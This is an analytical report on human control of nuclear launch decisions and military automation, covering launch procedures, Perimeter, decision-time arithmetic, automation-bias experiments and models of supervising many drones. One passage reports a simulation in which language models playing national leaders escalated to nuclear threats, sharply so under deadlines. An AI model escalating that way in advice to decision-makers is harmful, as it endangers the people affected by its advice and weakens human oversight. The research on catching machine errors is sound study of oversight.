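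A hypothetical example shows why silence is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that faults cut a command post off from the capital for an hour once every ten years, and that an attack destroys the capital once every thousand years. Faults would then cause 100 silences for every one caused by an attack, so a crew that launched on silence alone would be wrong 100 times out of 101. If the post also had sensors that always detected nuclear explosions and gave a false report during only one fault in a thousand, silence combined with a sensor report would be a false alarm about one time in 11. That is a much lower error rate, but still an appalling one for starting a nuclear war. The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently of the communications, but a cyberattack or a power cut might affect both.

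### Codes and the two-person rule

In the United States, the route from warning to launch runs roughly as follows.

1. Officers at warning centres assess the signals from satellites and radars, and a command centre brings the president and senior advisers into a conference call.
2. The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code from a card.
3. The command centre turns the choice into a short coded message and broadcasts it by several routes.
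4. Launch crews compare codes in the message with codes that they keep under lock, which tells them whether the order is genuine.
5. At least two people act together to launch the weapon.

Steps 4 and 5 mainly serve the "never" demand. An officer who has gone mad or joined the enemy cannot launch alone, and a forged message should fail the comparison. Neither step protects against a mistaken president. Advisers may object during the call, but the president needs nobody's agreement, and the crews check where the order came from without judging whether it is wise. The crews meet two of the four conditions for human control, time and equipment. They have very little information, and doubting the warning behind a lawful order gives them no authority to refuse it.

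When jamming blocks a launch order, the codes fail safe, because a crew with no message to authenticate does not launch. To help ensure that a valid order always gets through, the United States sends it by land lines, satellites and radio aircraft, so an enemy would have to block all of them. This redundancy eases the conflict between preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring ordered ones, without loosening control over the weapons, but engineers must defend each added route against false messages.

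Britain's missile submarines need no code from ashore to fire, as the Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2007. Launch procedures require several crew members to take part, and the navy relies on their discipline instead of an external lock. A British submarine could therefore still fire even if an attack had killed everyone in London who could have sent a code.

### Authority given in advance

Predelegation goes further by giving a subordinate advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, typically when an attack is under way and the leader cannot be reached in time. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower approved predelegation instructions for certain American commanders in the late 1950s, and that President Johnson's administration later revised them.

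The arrangement keeps a person in charge of the final act, and that person may be close enough to the fighting to know things that the capital does not. Its weakness is that the commander who gains authority when the link fails also decides whether it has failed, and nobody else can correct that judgement. Enemy jamming or a storm can create half of the conditions for gaining that authority without a shot being fired. A leader can reduce the danger by requiring physical evidence of nuclear explosions, limiting the weapons or targets, or setting an expiry date. Like time and area limits on a drone, these restrictions still apply when communications fail.

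Britain's letters of last resort deal with a slower decision. On taking office, a prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Prime ministers have not published what they wrote. Historians usually list the options as retaliating, holding fire, placing the submarine under an ally's command, or leaving the choice to the commander.

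Before opening the letter, the commander has to establish that Britain's government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the checks include listening for BBC Radio 4, which is useful evidence because it does not come from the military network that may have failed. Because an enemy cannot easily find the submarine, the commander can listen for hours or days without an incoming missile forcing a decision. But the prime minister chose the instructions perhaps years earlier, without knowing who would attack, why, or how many people would still be alive. A human has therefore decided how to respond, but without judging the actual circumstances, unless the letter leaves the decision to the commander.

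### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for the same emergency, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored for a nuclear attack and automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it could not contact the leadership. Most public knowledge of the details comes from people who worked on the system or interviewed those who did. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, described Perimeter in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, and the journalist David Hoffman later published fuller accounts.

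In their accounts, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. Perimeter then checked whether communications with the leadership still worked and whether sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If communications had failed and the sensors had recorded explosions, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gained authority to launch special rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, bypassing the ground networks that the attack had destroyed. Soviet forces put the system into service in the mid-1980s.

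Writers disagree about how much of this a machine could do alone. Some describe Perimeter as a doomsday device that could launch without anyone's consent. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it, which is consistent with there being officers in the bunker. Perimeter's present form is even less clear. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty, but his remark does not establish whether Russia keeps it switched on in peacetime, which sensors it uses now, or what the officers may refuse to do.

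If the accounts are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to people. A government could run such a system and claim that it maintains human control over the decision. But the officers would be cut off from everyone who could tell them more, with sensor readings as their main evidence and a duty that favoured firing. Yarynich defended the system on the grounds that it gave leaders more time. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died.

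One argument in Vaddi's conversation with ChinaTalk is that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. The difference in their forces gives this some support. The United States keeps a large share of its deployed warheads on submarines, which can survive a first strike and wait for orders, while Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles.

### The minutes available

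The pressure for a fast decision comes from missiles that an enemy could destroy before they leave the ground. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less. If a leader wants to launch before it lands, the time for judgement *J* is the flight time *F* minus everything else that has to happen:

*J* = *F* − (*d* + *a* + *c* + *t* + *e*)

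Here *d* is the time needed to detect and report the launch, *a* to assess the report, *c* to assemble and brief the conference, *t* to authenticate and transmit the order, and *e* for the crews to launch their missiles. Governments keep the real timings secret, and the timings would vary with the attack. The figures below are round numbers chosen to illustrate the sum.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Submarine missile, every step rushed |
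|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Detection and report | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assessment | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Conference and briefing | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Authentication and transmission | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Crew action | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Left for judgement | 12 | −6 | 2 |

In an attack by a land-based missile, the briefing ends at minute 11 and the leader has to decide by minute 23. That leaves only 12 minutes to determine whether the attack is real, who launched it and what a response would achieve. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

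Waiting for better evidence also takes time. Satellites detect the heat of a launch early, but ground radars cannot detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon. If radar confirmation arrived at minute 15, a leader who waited for it would have eight minutes left. A communications fault that cut off the conference line for three minutes would reduce the original 12 minutes to nine.

At the ordinary pace, the submarine missile lands before the procedure is complete, leaving no time for judgement. Rushing every step leaves two minutes for judgement, but it also cuts the assessment to two minutes. If the missile is aimed at the capital and the silos are safe, the order only has to leave the capital before impact, so the crews' time no longer counts. The rushed procedure then leaves five minutes for judgement, while the ordinary one still finishes two minutes too late.

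These deadlines apply only if a state chooses to launch before the attack lands. A state that can retaliate with submarines does not have to launch that early. It can absorb the attack, find out what happened and then decide, provided that somebody with authority survives and can communicate with the submarines. Predelegation, the letters and Perimeter are all meant to meet that condition.

### Whether faster software gives time back

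Suppose software reduced assessment from five minutes to one. With a land-based missile, the time for judgement would rise from 12 minutes to 16. With a submarine missile at the ordinary pace, it would rise from minus six minutes to minus two, which still leaves no time for judgement. The land-based case gains usable time because the missile's flight fixes the deadline, and faster analysis does not bring that deadline forward.

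The leader's gain depends on how the government uses the four minutes. It could wait for radar confirmation or have a second team check the first team's work. It could also prepare more elaborate attack options, or start the conference later because the software seems reliable. Leaders also need time to understand an assessment. If a program produces a high-confidence assessment in one minute without an explanation, officers may need the other four to decide whether to believe it. The General Assembly warned in resolution 80/23 that AI could shorten the time for response and distort the setting in which people decide. Kimball argues that a faster tempo also endangers oversight of the plans a president would choose from, long before any warning arrives.

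Software may also change when the time for a decision begins and ends. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the weapons beforehand. If a forecast arrives an hour before the enemy's launch, anyone who wants to stop it has to act within that hour, because the deadline is now the predicted launch rather than the missile's impact. They have to rely on evidence that the enemy is about to launch, and if the prediction is wrong, there was never an attack to prevent. The enemy may also see preparations against its missiles and decide that it has to use them soon.

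A simulation at King's College London suggests that some software may react badly to deadlines. Three language models played leaders in invented nuclear crises, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. The 95 per cent in the headline refers to games with nuclear signalling, while 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the researchers set explicit deadlines. No government is known to use such a model to decide on a launch, newer models have since appeared, and a game between programs cannot show how an officer would use their advice. Still, the result is a reason to test any advisory software under deadlines, since officers would face one in a real warning.

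On these figures, faster assessment helps most where there was already some time to decide. It helps only if the government keeps the same deadline and gives the minutes saved to the person deciding, and existing commitments do not require the government to do either.

### The argument over automated threats

An automated launch system would remove the need for those minutes. It might also make a nuclear threat against another nuclear power more believable. Carrying out such a threat would invite destruction in return, so the target may expect the leader to back down. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine can no longer back down, or can at least claim to have given up that choice.

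Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* with an experiment in Britain. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO comes to its aid. Some participants read that people would carry out the threat. Others read that Putin had announced that AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, according to the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). More than 100 members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public took part, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*. Automation made the public about 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and made the members of parliament about 9 per cent more willing to back away from defending Estonia. Schwartz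 and Horowitz call the effects significant but moderate, and many participants did not change their position.

The result for the politicians needs some caution. If about 50 politicians read each version and the gap was nine percentage points, the difference was four or five people. Answering a survey is also very different from advising a government under threat. More importantly, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would probably not know whether it was. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat, and they deliberately tested a strong version of the threat.

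The doubt arises for the same reason that human control is hard to verify, which is that outsiders cannot inspect the software. A state can prove neither that a person remains in charge nor that it has removed the person. This gives it a reason to bluff, according to Fakti.bg's report on the two researchers' analysis. A target that suspects a bluff may defy the threat, which would be disastrous if the system is real.

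Schwartz and Horowitz present their finding as a warning about coercion, whereas Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin recommend automation for deterrence. They have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, so that no enemy could hope to escape retaliation by striking Washington first. Their case is strongest in the submarine column of the table, where even a rushed procedure leaves almost no time for judgement. Critics usually reply that submarines at sea already guarantee retaliation without requiring any person or machine to decide within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the submarines still need an order, but spare communications routes and a clear line of succession would address that gap while leaving a person able to refuse.

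What triggers an automatic launch system matters as much as the automation. According to published accounts, Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The system in the British experiment would react to aircraft deployments, which happen in peacetime and are easy for sensors to misread. Suppose such a system received a convincing false signal once every 20 years on average. The chance of an accidental launch would be about 5 per cent if Russia left it on for a year, and about 0.8 per cent over a two-month crisis. An opponent could also set it off by hacking it, or by moving aircraft without understanding Russia's threat.

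The case for human control starts from the possibility that a person will refuse to launch. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, and people doubted the reports enough not to launch. A War on the Rocks article on nuclear stability argues that AI often lacks the understanding of context that such doubt requires. A defender of automation can reply that people also panic, obey mistaken orders and follow wrong advice. The article partly agrees, holding that a human in the loop is not enough by itself. Human error is a good reason to give leaders more time and better evidence. It is a much weaker reason to automate launch, because false warnings could still occur and there would be no person to catch them.

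Russia, the state in the scenario, did not join the 2022 and 2024 commitments and voted against resolution 80/23, so announcing such a system would not violate any of them.

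## Experiments on automation bias

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations adds safety only by noticing the wrong ones. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people notice them. They usually give volunteers an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, make sure the right answer is also visible on the screen, and count the mistakes. An operator who missed a bus that the software had failed to mark would be making an omission error. An operator who approved a strike on a farm lorry that the software had wrongly recommended would be making a commission error.

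### The simulated cockpit

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka described the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when a gauge went into the red, and reported when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

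The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent. Those without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Students who thought of the aid as taking over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds.

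The students with the aid scored higher overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 routine events and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap on those 12 events as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. A commander would keep the aid if all errors counted equally, but might not if striking a bus counted as worse than missing ten trucks.

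Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and explained both complacency and automation bias through attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, unlike the gauges. People may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, so a record of where they looked does not prove that they checked. Parasuraman and Manzey found these failures in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their explanation suggests that these failures are more likely when an operator supervises several drones at once, because the operator must divide attention among them.

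### Redirecting missiles and identifying aircraft

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied automation bias in the control of missiles that people can redirect in flight. An operator may have to decide quickly which missile to divert to a new target, while software works out the options. Cummings argued in 2004 that time pressure can make automation bias worse, because people tend not to look for evidence against a solution the computer has already produced. She favoured aids that take over the monotonous work and keep the operator active in the decision.

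In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simpler military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and they made its advice wrong half the time.

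People's willingness to change their answers depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI into a single index. After advice from an algorithm, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

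The curve measures reliance, not error. Half the advice was right, so many of the changes were improvements. The results for people who had done badly in practice show error more directly. Only about half of the changes were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Few people also scored near the top of the index. Three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

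A bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. During practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50. Someone who is guessing has no strong reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so we can learn little from a change of mind about whether that person would overrule good evidence. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by saying they had no reason to expect the people who do such work to perform differently, but a later experiment provides one.

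### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

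| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed the first answer after advice, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Its figures are also adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets' figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent), but the civilians' interval starts at 15.0 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often.

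The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI exposure, since neither AI background nor attitudes to AI were significantly linked to errors once they had separated cadets from civilians. However, a simple trend line could miss a curve like the one in the larger survey. Other differences between the groups may matter more. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022. The cadets answered three years later, as volunteers from a compulsory course, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They may have tried harder at a task that resembled their future work.

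Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. One piece of evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. This could not help them in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, though it would be sensible in most jobs. An officer could likewise rely more on a system because its manufacturer claims to have tested it thoroughly, whether or not the claim is true. The cadets made little distinction between human and AI advisers, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

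The results on under-reliance are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. The calculation for the cadets uses 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If about half the 516 rounds carried correct advice, the reported figure would mean that cadets rejected it nearly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who usually knew the answer.

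The order of the task may also have made the cadets seem less prone to automation bias than a working analyst would be. They had to commit to an answer before they heard any advice, whereas an analyst reviewing a list of targets sees the software's label first and may never form a separate opinion. This may partly explain why the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in 12 while Skitka's students followed two in three, although the students also had a joystick to manage. An army could have its analysts answer before they see the label, but it would lose much of the time the software was meant to save.

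### Approval rates and catch rates

Suppose software makes 1,000 targeting recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors and misses 15. A hasty reviewer catches 20 per cent and misses 40. If neither rejects any correct recommendations, the careful reviewer approves 96.5 per cent of the list and the hasty one 99 per cent. An inspector who saw only these approval rates might conclude that both reviewers were approving recommendations with little scrutiny.

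The approval rate can even be identical. An erratic reviewer might catch ten errors and also reject 25 correct recommendations.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors approved | Correct ones rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35 | 15 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Hasty | 10 | 40 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Erratic | 10 | 40 | 25 | 96.5% |

The careful and erratic reviewers each reject 35 recommendations, but the erratic one lets through 25 more errors. A minimum number of rejections would therefore be a poor target for supervisors to set, because reviewers could meet it by refusing strikes at random.

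The useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and after a strike there may be nobody on the ground to find out. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by inserting known mistakes into the reviewer's work.

Catching an error reduces harm only if the overseer can then act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they point out that an overseer needs effective ways to intervene as well as the ability to detect errors. If the careful reviewer noticed ten of the 35 errors only after a jammer had cut the link to the weapon, 25 wrong strikes would go ahead instead of 15. Severity can also change the ranking, since 15 strikes on crowded buses would be worse than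 40 on empty fields.

### What helps people catch errors

Time pressure should lower the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer with 1,000 recommendations and a ten-hour shift has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer can check only 300. A reviewer who chose those 300 at random and caught every error among them would stop about 15 of the 50 errors. One who could tell which cases were doubtful would catch more.

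In their aircraft experiments, Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time. The partly hidden aircraft resemble images from a video feed damaged by jamming. In that case, relying more on advice is reasonable if the advice comes from another sensor. If the software has only the same damaged video, its advice may also be a guess.

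People can become worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is very reliable. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more reliable machine may still be worth having. Suppose better software makes ten errors in 1,000 instead of 50, and the reviewer, seeing so few, catches only 20 per cent of them instead of 70. Eight errors get through instead of 15. But if the enemy adopts a new camouflage and the software returns to 50 errors, 40 will get through unless the reviewer becomes more alert.

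People can also rely too little on automation. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a system's failure made people distrust it even though it was normally very reliable. Confidence in one's own skill has a similar effect. In their survey, people who got every practice answer wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with perfect practice scores did so 18 per cent of the time. Some of that caution was probably sensible, since the better identifiers needed less help. It becomes under-reliance when a confident operator ignores a correct warning that the object on the screen is a civilian bus.

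In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as well tested made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. The description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI, and those with below-average trust paid it little attention. It applied to the algorithm as a whole, whereas a targeting display might show a confidence percentage for each object, which could direct a reviewer towards the doubtful cases. These percentages would do harm if the software were confidently wrong, because the reviewer would then spend the least time on the worst mistakes.

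Explanations are a common remedy for automation bias but do not reliably reduce it. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In the drone example, a heat map showing why the software classified the vehicle as a truck might reassure the operator without adding new evidence.

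The participants may matter as much as the explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result of tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias or none. With so few studies the pattern is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the gap between cadets and civilians.

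Training has had mixed results. Skitka ran a further experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students who could check followed 3.84 of them on average, and those who had to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had learned about the bias followed 2.59, so they caught about 57 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with 36 per cent for those who were only told they could check. This improvement counts against Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias, if "prevent" includes reducing it. But the training made no difference to omission errors.

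Two other remedies in the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction and adding a second crew member, did not measurably reduce errors. The word may have had no effect because a prompt that always appears carries no information. The co-pilots had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two reviewers catch twice as many mistakes.

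Lawmakers have relied on awareness despite this uneven record. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this does not adequately address the system's design or the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but the same objection applies to an army that warns its analysts about automation bias and then gives them 36 seconds per target.

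Accountability seems to help when people feel accountable. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused the difference, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. For an army, it also matters what people have to account for, since an analyst who must justify only refusals has a reason to approve.

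### People with lives at stake

Skitka's two groups of students faced the same unannounced events and were randomly assigned to work with or without the aid, so the aid caused the difference in misses. Laboratory experiments like this are good at showing causes but much worse at predicting how many errors an analyst in a war would catch.

Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen automation bias. Someone who knows that a wrong approval may kill a family has far more reason to look closely than a student earning course credit, and Horowitz and Kahn note research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. But refusing to approve a target can also lead to deaths, and an analyst who has seen an enemy gun kill friendly soldiers may treat a missed target as the worse mistake.

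Errors in the field are also rarer and harder to spot. The adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, and the cadets spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey. But an analyst may work for months with software that is usually right, and Lyell and Coiera's evidence suggests that people check less well in those conditions. The cadets also had a guide they could use to settle every easier case, while a drone operator may have to decide whether a man carrying a pipe is a soldier, using a picture that the enemy is trying to falsify or jam, as a superior waits for an answer.

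Even experienced operators' memories of their decisions can be unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A drone operator could likewise sincerely recall seeing a gun on the back of a truck when the video had shown none. An investigator who wanted to know whether the operator had checked the video would need a recording of the screen, with the time of each command.

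## Models and experiments on supervising many machines over a poor link

In the experiments on automated advice, people saw one case at a time on a screen that always worked. An operator in charge of several drones also has to decide which one to look at, and can communicate with it only when the radio link is working. Engineers have a simple model of how one person divides attention among many machines, which can account for a slow link but not for the loss of the link.

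### How many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood related it to how long a robot can work unattended and how long a person needs to deal with it. The usual form of the equation uses neglect time (*NT*), which runs until an unattended machine's performance drops below a chosen standard, and interaction time (*IT*), the length of each intervention.

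fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose each drone can fly for 90 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 15 seconds. After helping the first drone, the operator has 90 seconds to help six others before the first needs help again. The fan-out is 90/15 + 1, or 7.

That operator is busy all the time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent limit, the operator could supervise only four drones.

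Cummings and Mitchell also pointed out that machines have to wait for people. A drone may need help while the operator is busy with another one, or the operator may not notice that it needs help. They added this waiting time, *WT*, to the equation:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Their waiting time has human causes, but a slow link can have a similar effect. If the operator loses 15 seconds waiting for the picture to arrive and the command to get through, each intervention takes 30 seconds instead of 15, and the fan-out falls from 7 to 4.

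| Waiting per intervention | Fan-out in the equation |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 15 seconds | 4 |
| 75 seconds | 2 |
| 300 seconds | 1.3 |

The figure of 4 applies if the operator sits idle during the delay. An operator who dealt with another drone in the meantime might not need to give up any drones, but each would then spend a quarter of its time below the acceptable standard, compared with a seventh on a good link. Switching also takes time, because the operator has to work out again what each drone is doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that time separately.

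During an outage, nothing gets through. Suppose seven drones need attention in turn, one every 15 seconds, and a jammer cuts the link for 45 seconds just as the first becomes due. Three drones become due during the outage. The fourth becomes due as the link returns, but the operator has to clear the queue first, so it also waits 45 seconds, as do the remaining three. With only four drones, evenly spaced, the first would still wait 45 seconds but the last only about 11.

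Once an outage outlasts the neglect time, every drone falls below the standard before anyone can reach it, and the operator is no longer supervising any of them. The equation does not account for this. As the waiting time grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero but the 1 remains, so the last row of the table still shows a fan-out above 1. The 1 stands for the machine that the operator is dealing with, and during an outage there is no such machine. Giving each operator fewer drones does not help then, and the result depends on the lost-link behaviour that people set beforehand.

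Neglect time also changes with what a drone is doing. Over open sea it might be an hour. In the last minute of an attack on a truck near a village, the operator's approval can go out of date within seconds if a bus pulls up. An army that measured neglect time on transit flights would get a fan-out that did not apply to attacks. The equation also assumes identical drones with independent tasks. But drones attacking together tend to need attention at the same time, so a queue can form even when the average workload is low.

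### Waiting in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell measured wait times in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences, rerouting them when plans changed and answering questions from a superior. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used a table of times, three used a graphical timeline, and three used a timeline with computer recommendations. The last three had a timeline and software that armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

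Drones waited an average of about 82 seconds during interventions, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator was free but had not noticed the problem. When Cummings and Mitchell included queues and unnoticed problems, the predicted fan-out in the busy session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. It fell by 36 per cent even with the software that fired by itself, because people had less work to do but still had to notice when the plan was wrong. These percentages are rough, since only three people used each display.

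Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe how two operators handled the busy session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to watch all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. Ignoring some of the drones worked better in the simulator, but it would be dangerous with weapons that attack unless someone objects, because the ignored drones would fire.

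The people who received computer recommendations performed worst in the busy session. Their display was meant to reduce their workload by highlighting periods, up to 15 minutes ahead, when several drones would need attention at once. Instead it added to their workload, because they kept asking to postpone attacks to smooth out the schedule and neglected what the drones were doing at the time.

### Approval and veto

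The choice between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto determines what happens when a link fails, and it may also affect how well people supervise drones when the link works. In a 2002 experiment with people supervising up to four simulated drones, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared approval, a veto and manual control. Requiring approval gave the best performance and awareness of the situation.

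Accounts of their 2004 follow-up study conflict. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) write in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that both studies found approval superior to a veto. Cummings and Mitchell, who co-wrote that review, report elsewhere that the second study found no difference. The safer reading is that one experiment favoured approval and nobody has clearly repeated the result.

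The 12-person experiment included a direct test of whether people stopped wrong attacks. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who overlooked the message could go on to destroy the target. Operators made this mistake in seven of a nominal 36 opportunities in the busy sessions (roughly one in five) and in one of a nominal 24 in the quieter ones.

People with the veto made more of these mistakes than people who fired the weapons themselves using either kind of timeline. Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of automation bias. But people using the plain table also fired every weapon themselves, and they too made more mistakes than those two groups. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, and eight mistakes across four displays are too few to show whether a veto is worse.

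Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe work by Dunlap and others in which operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones and could accept or reject each proposed plan. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

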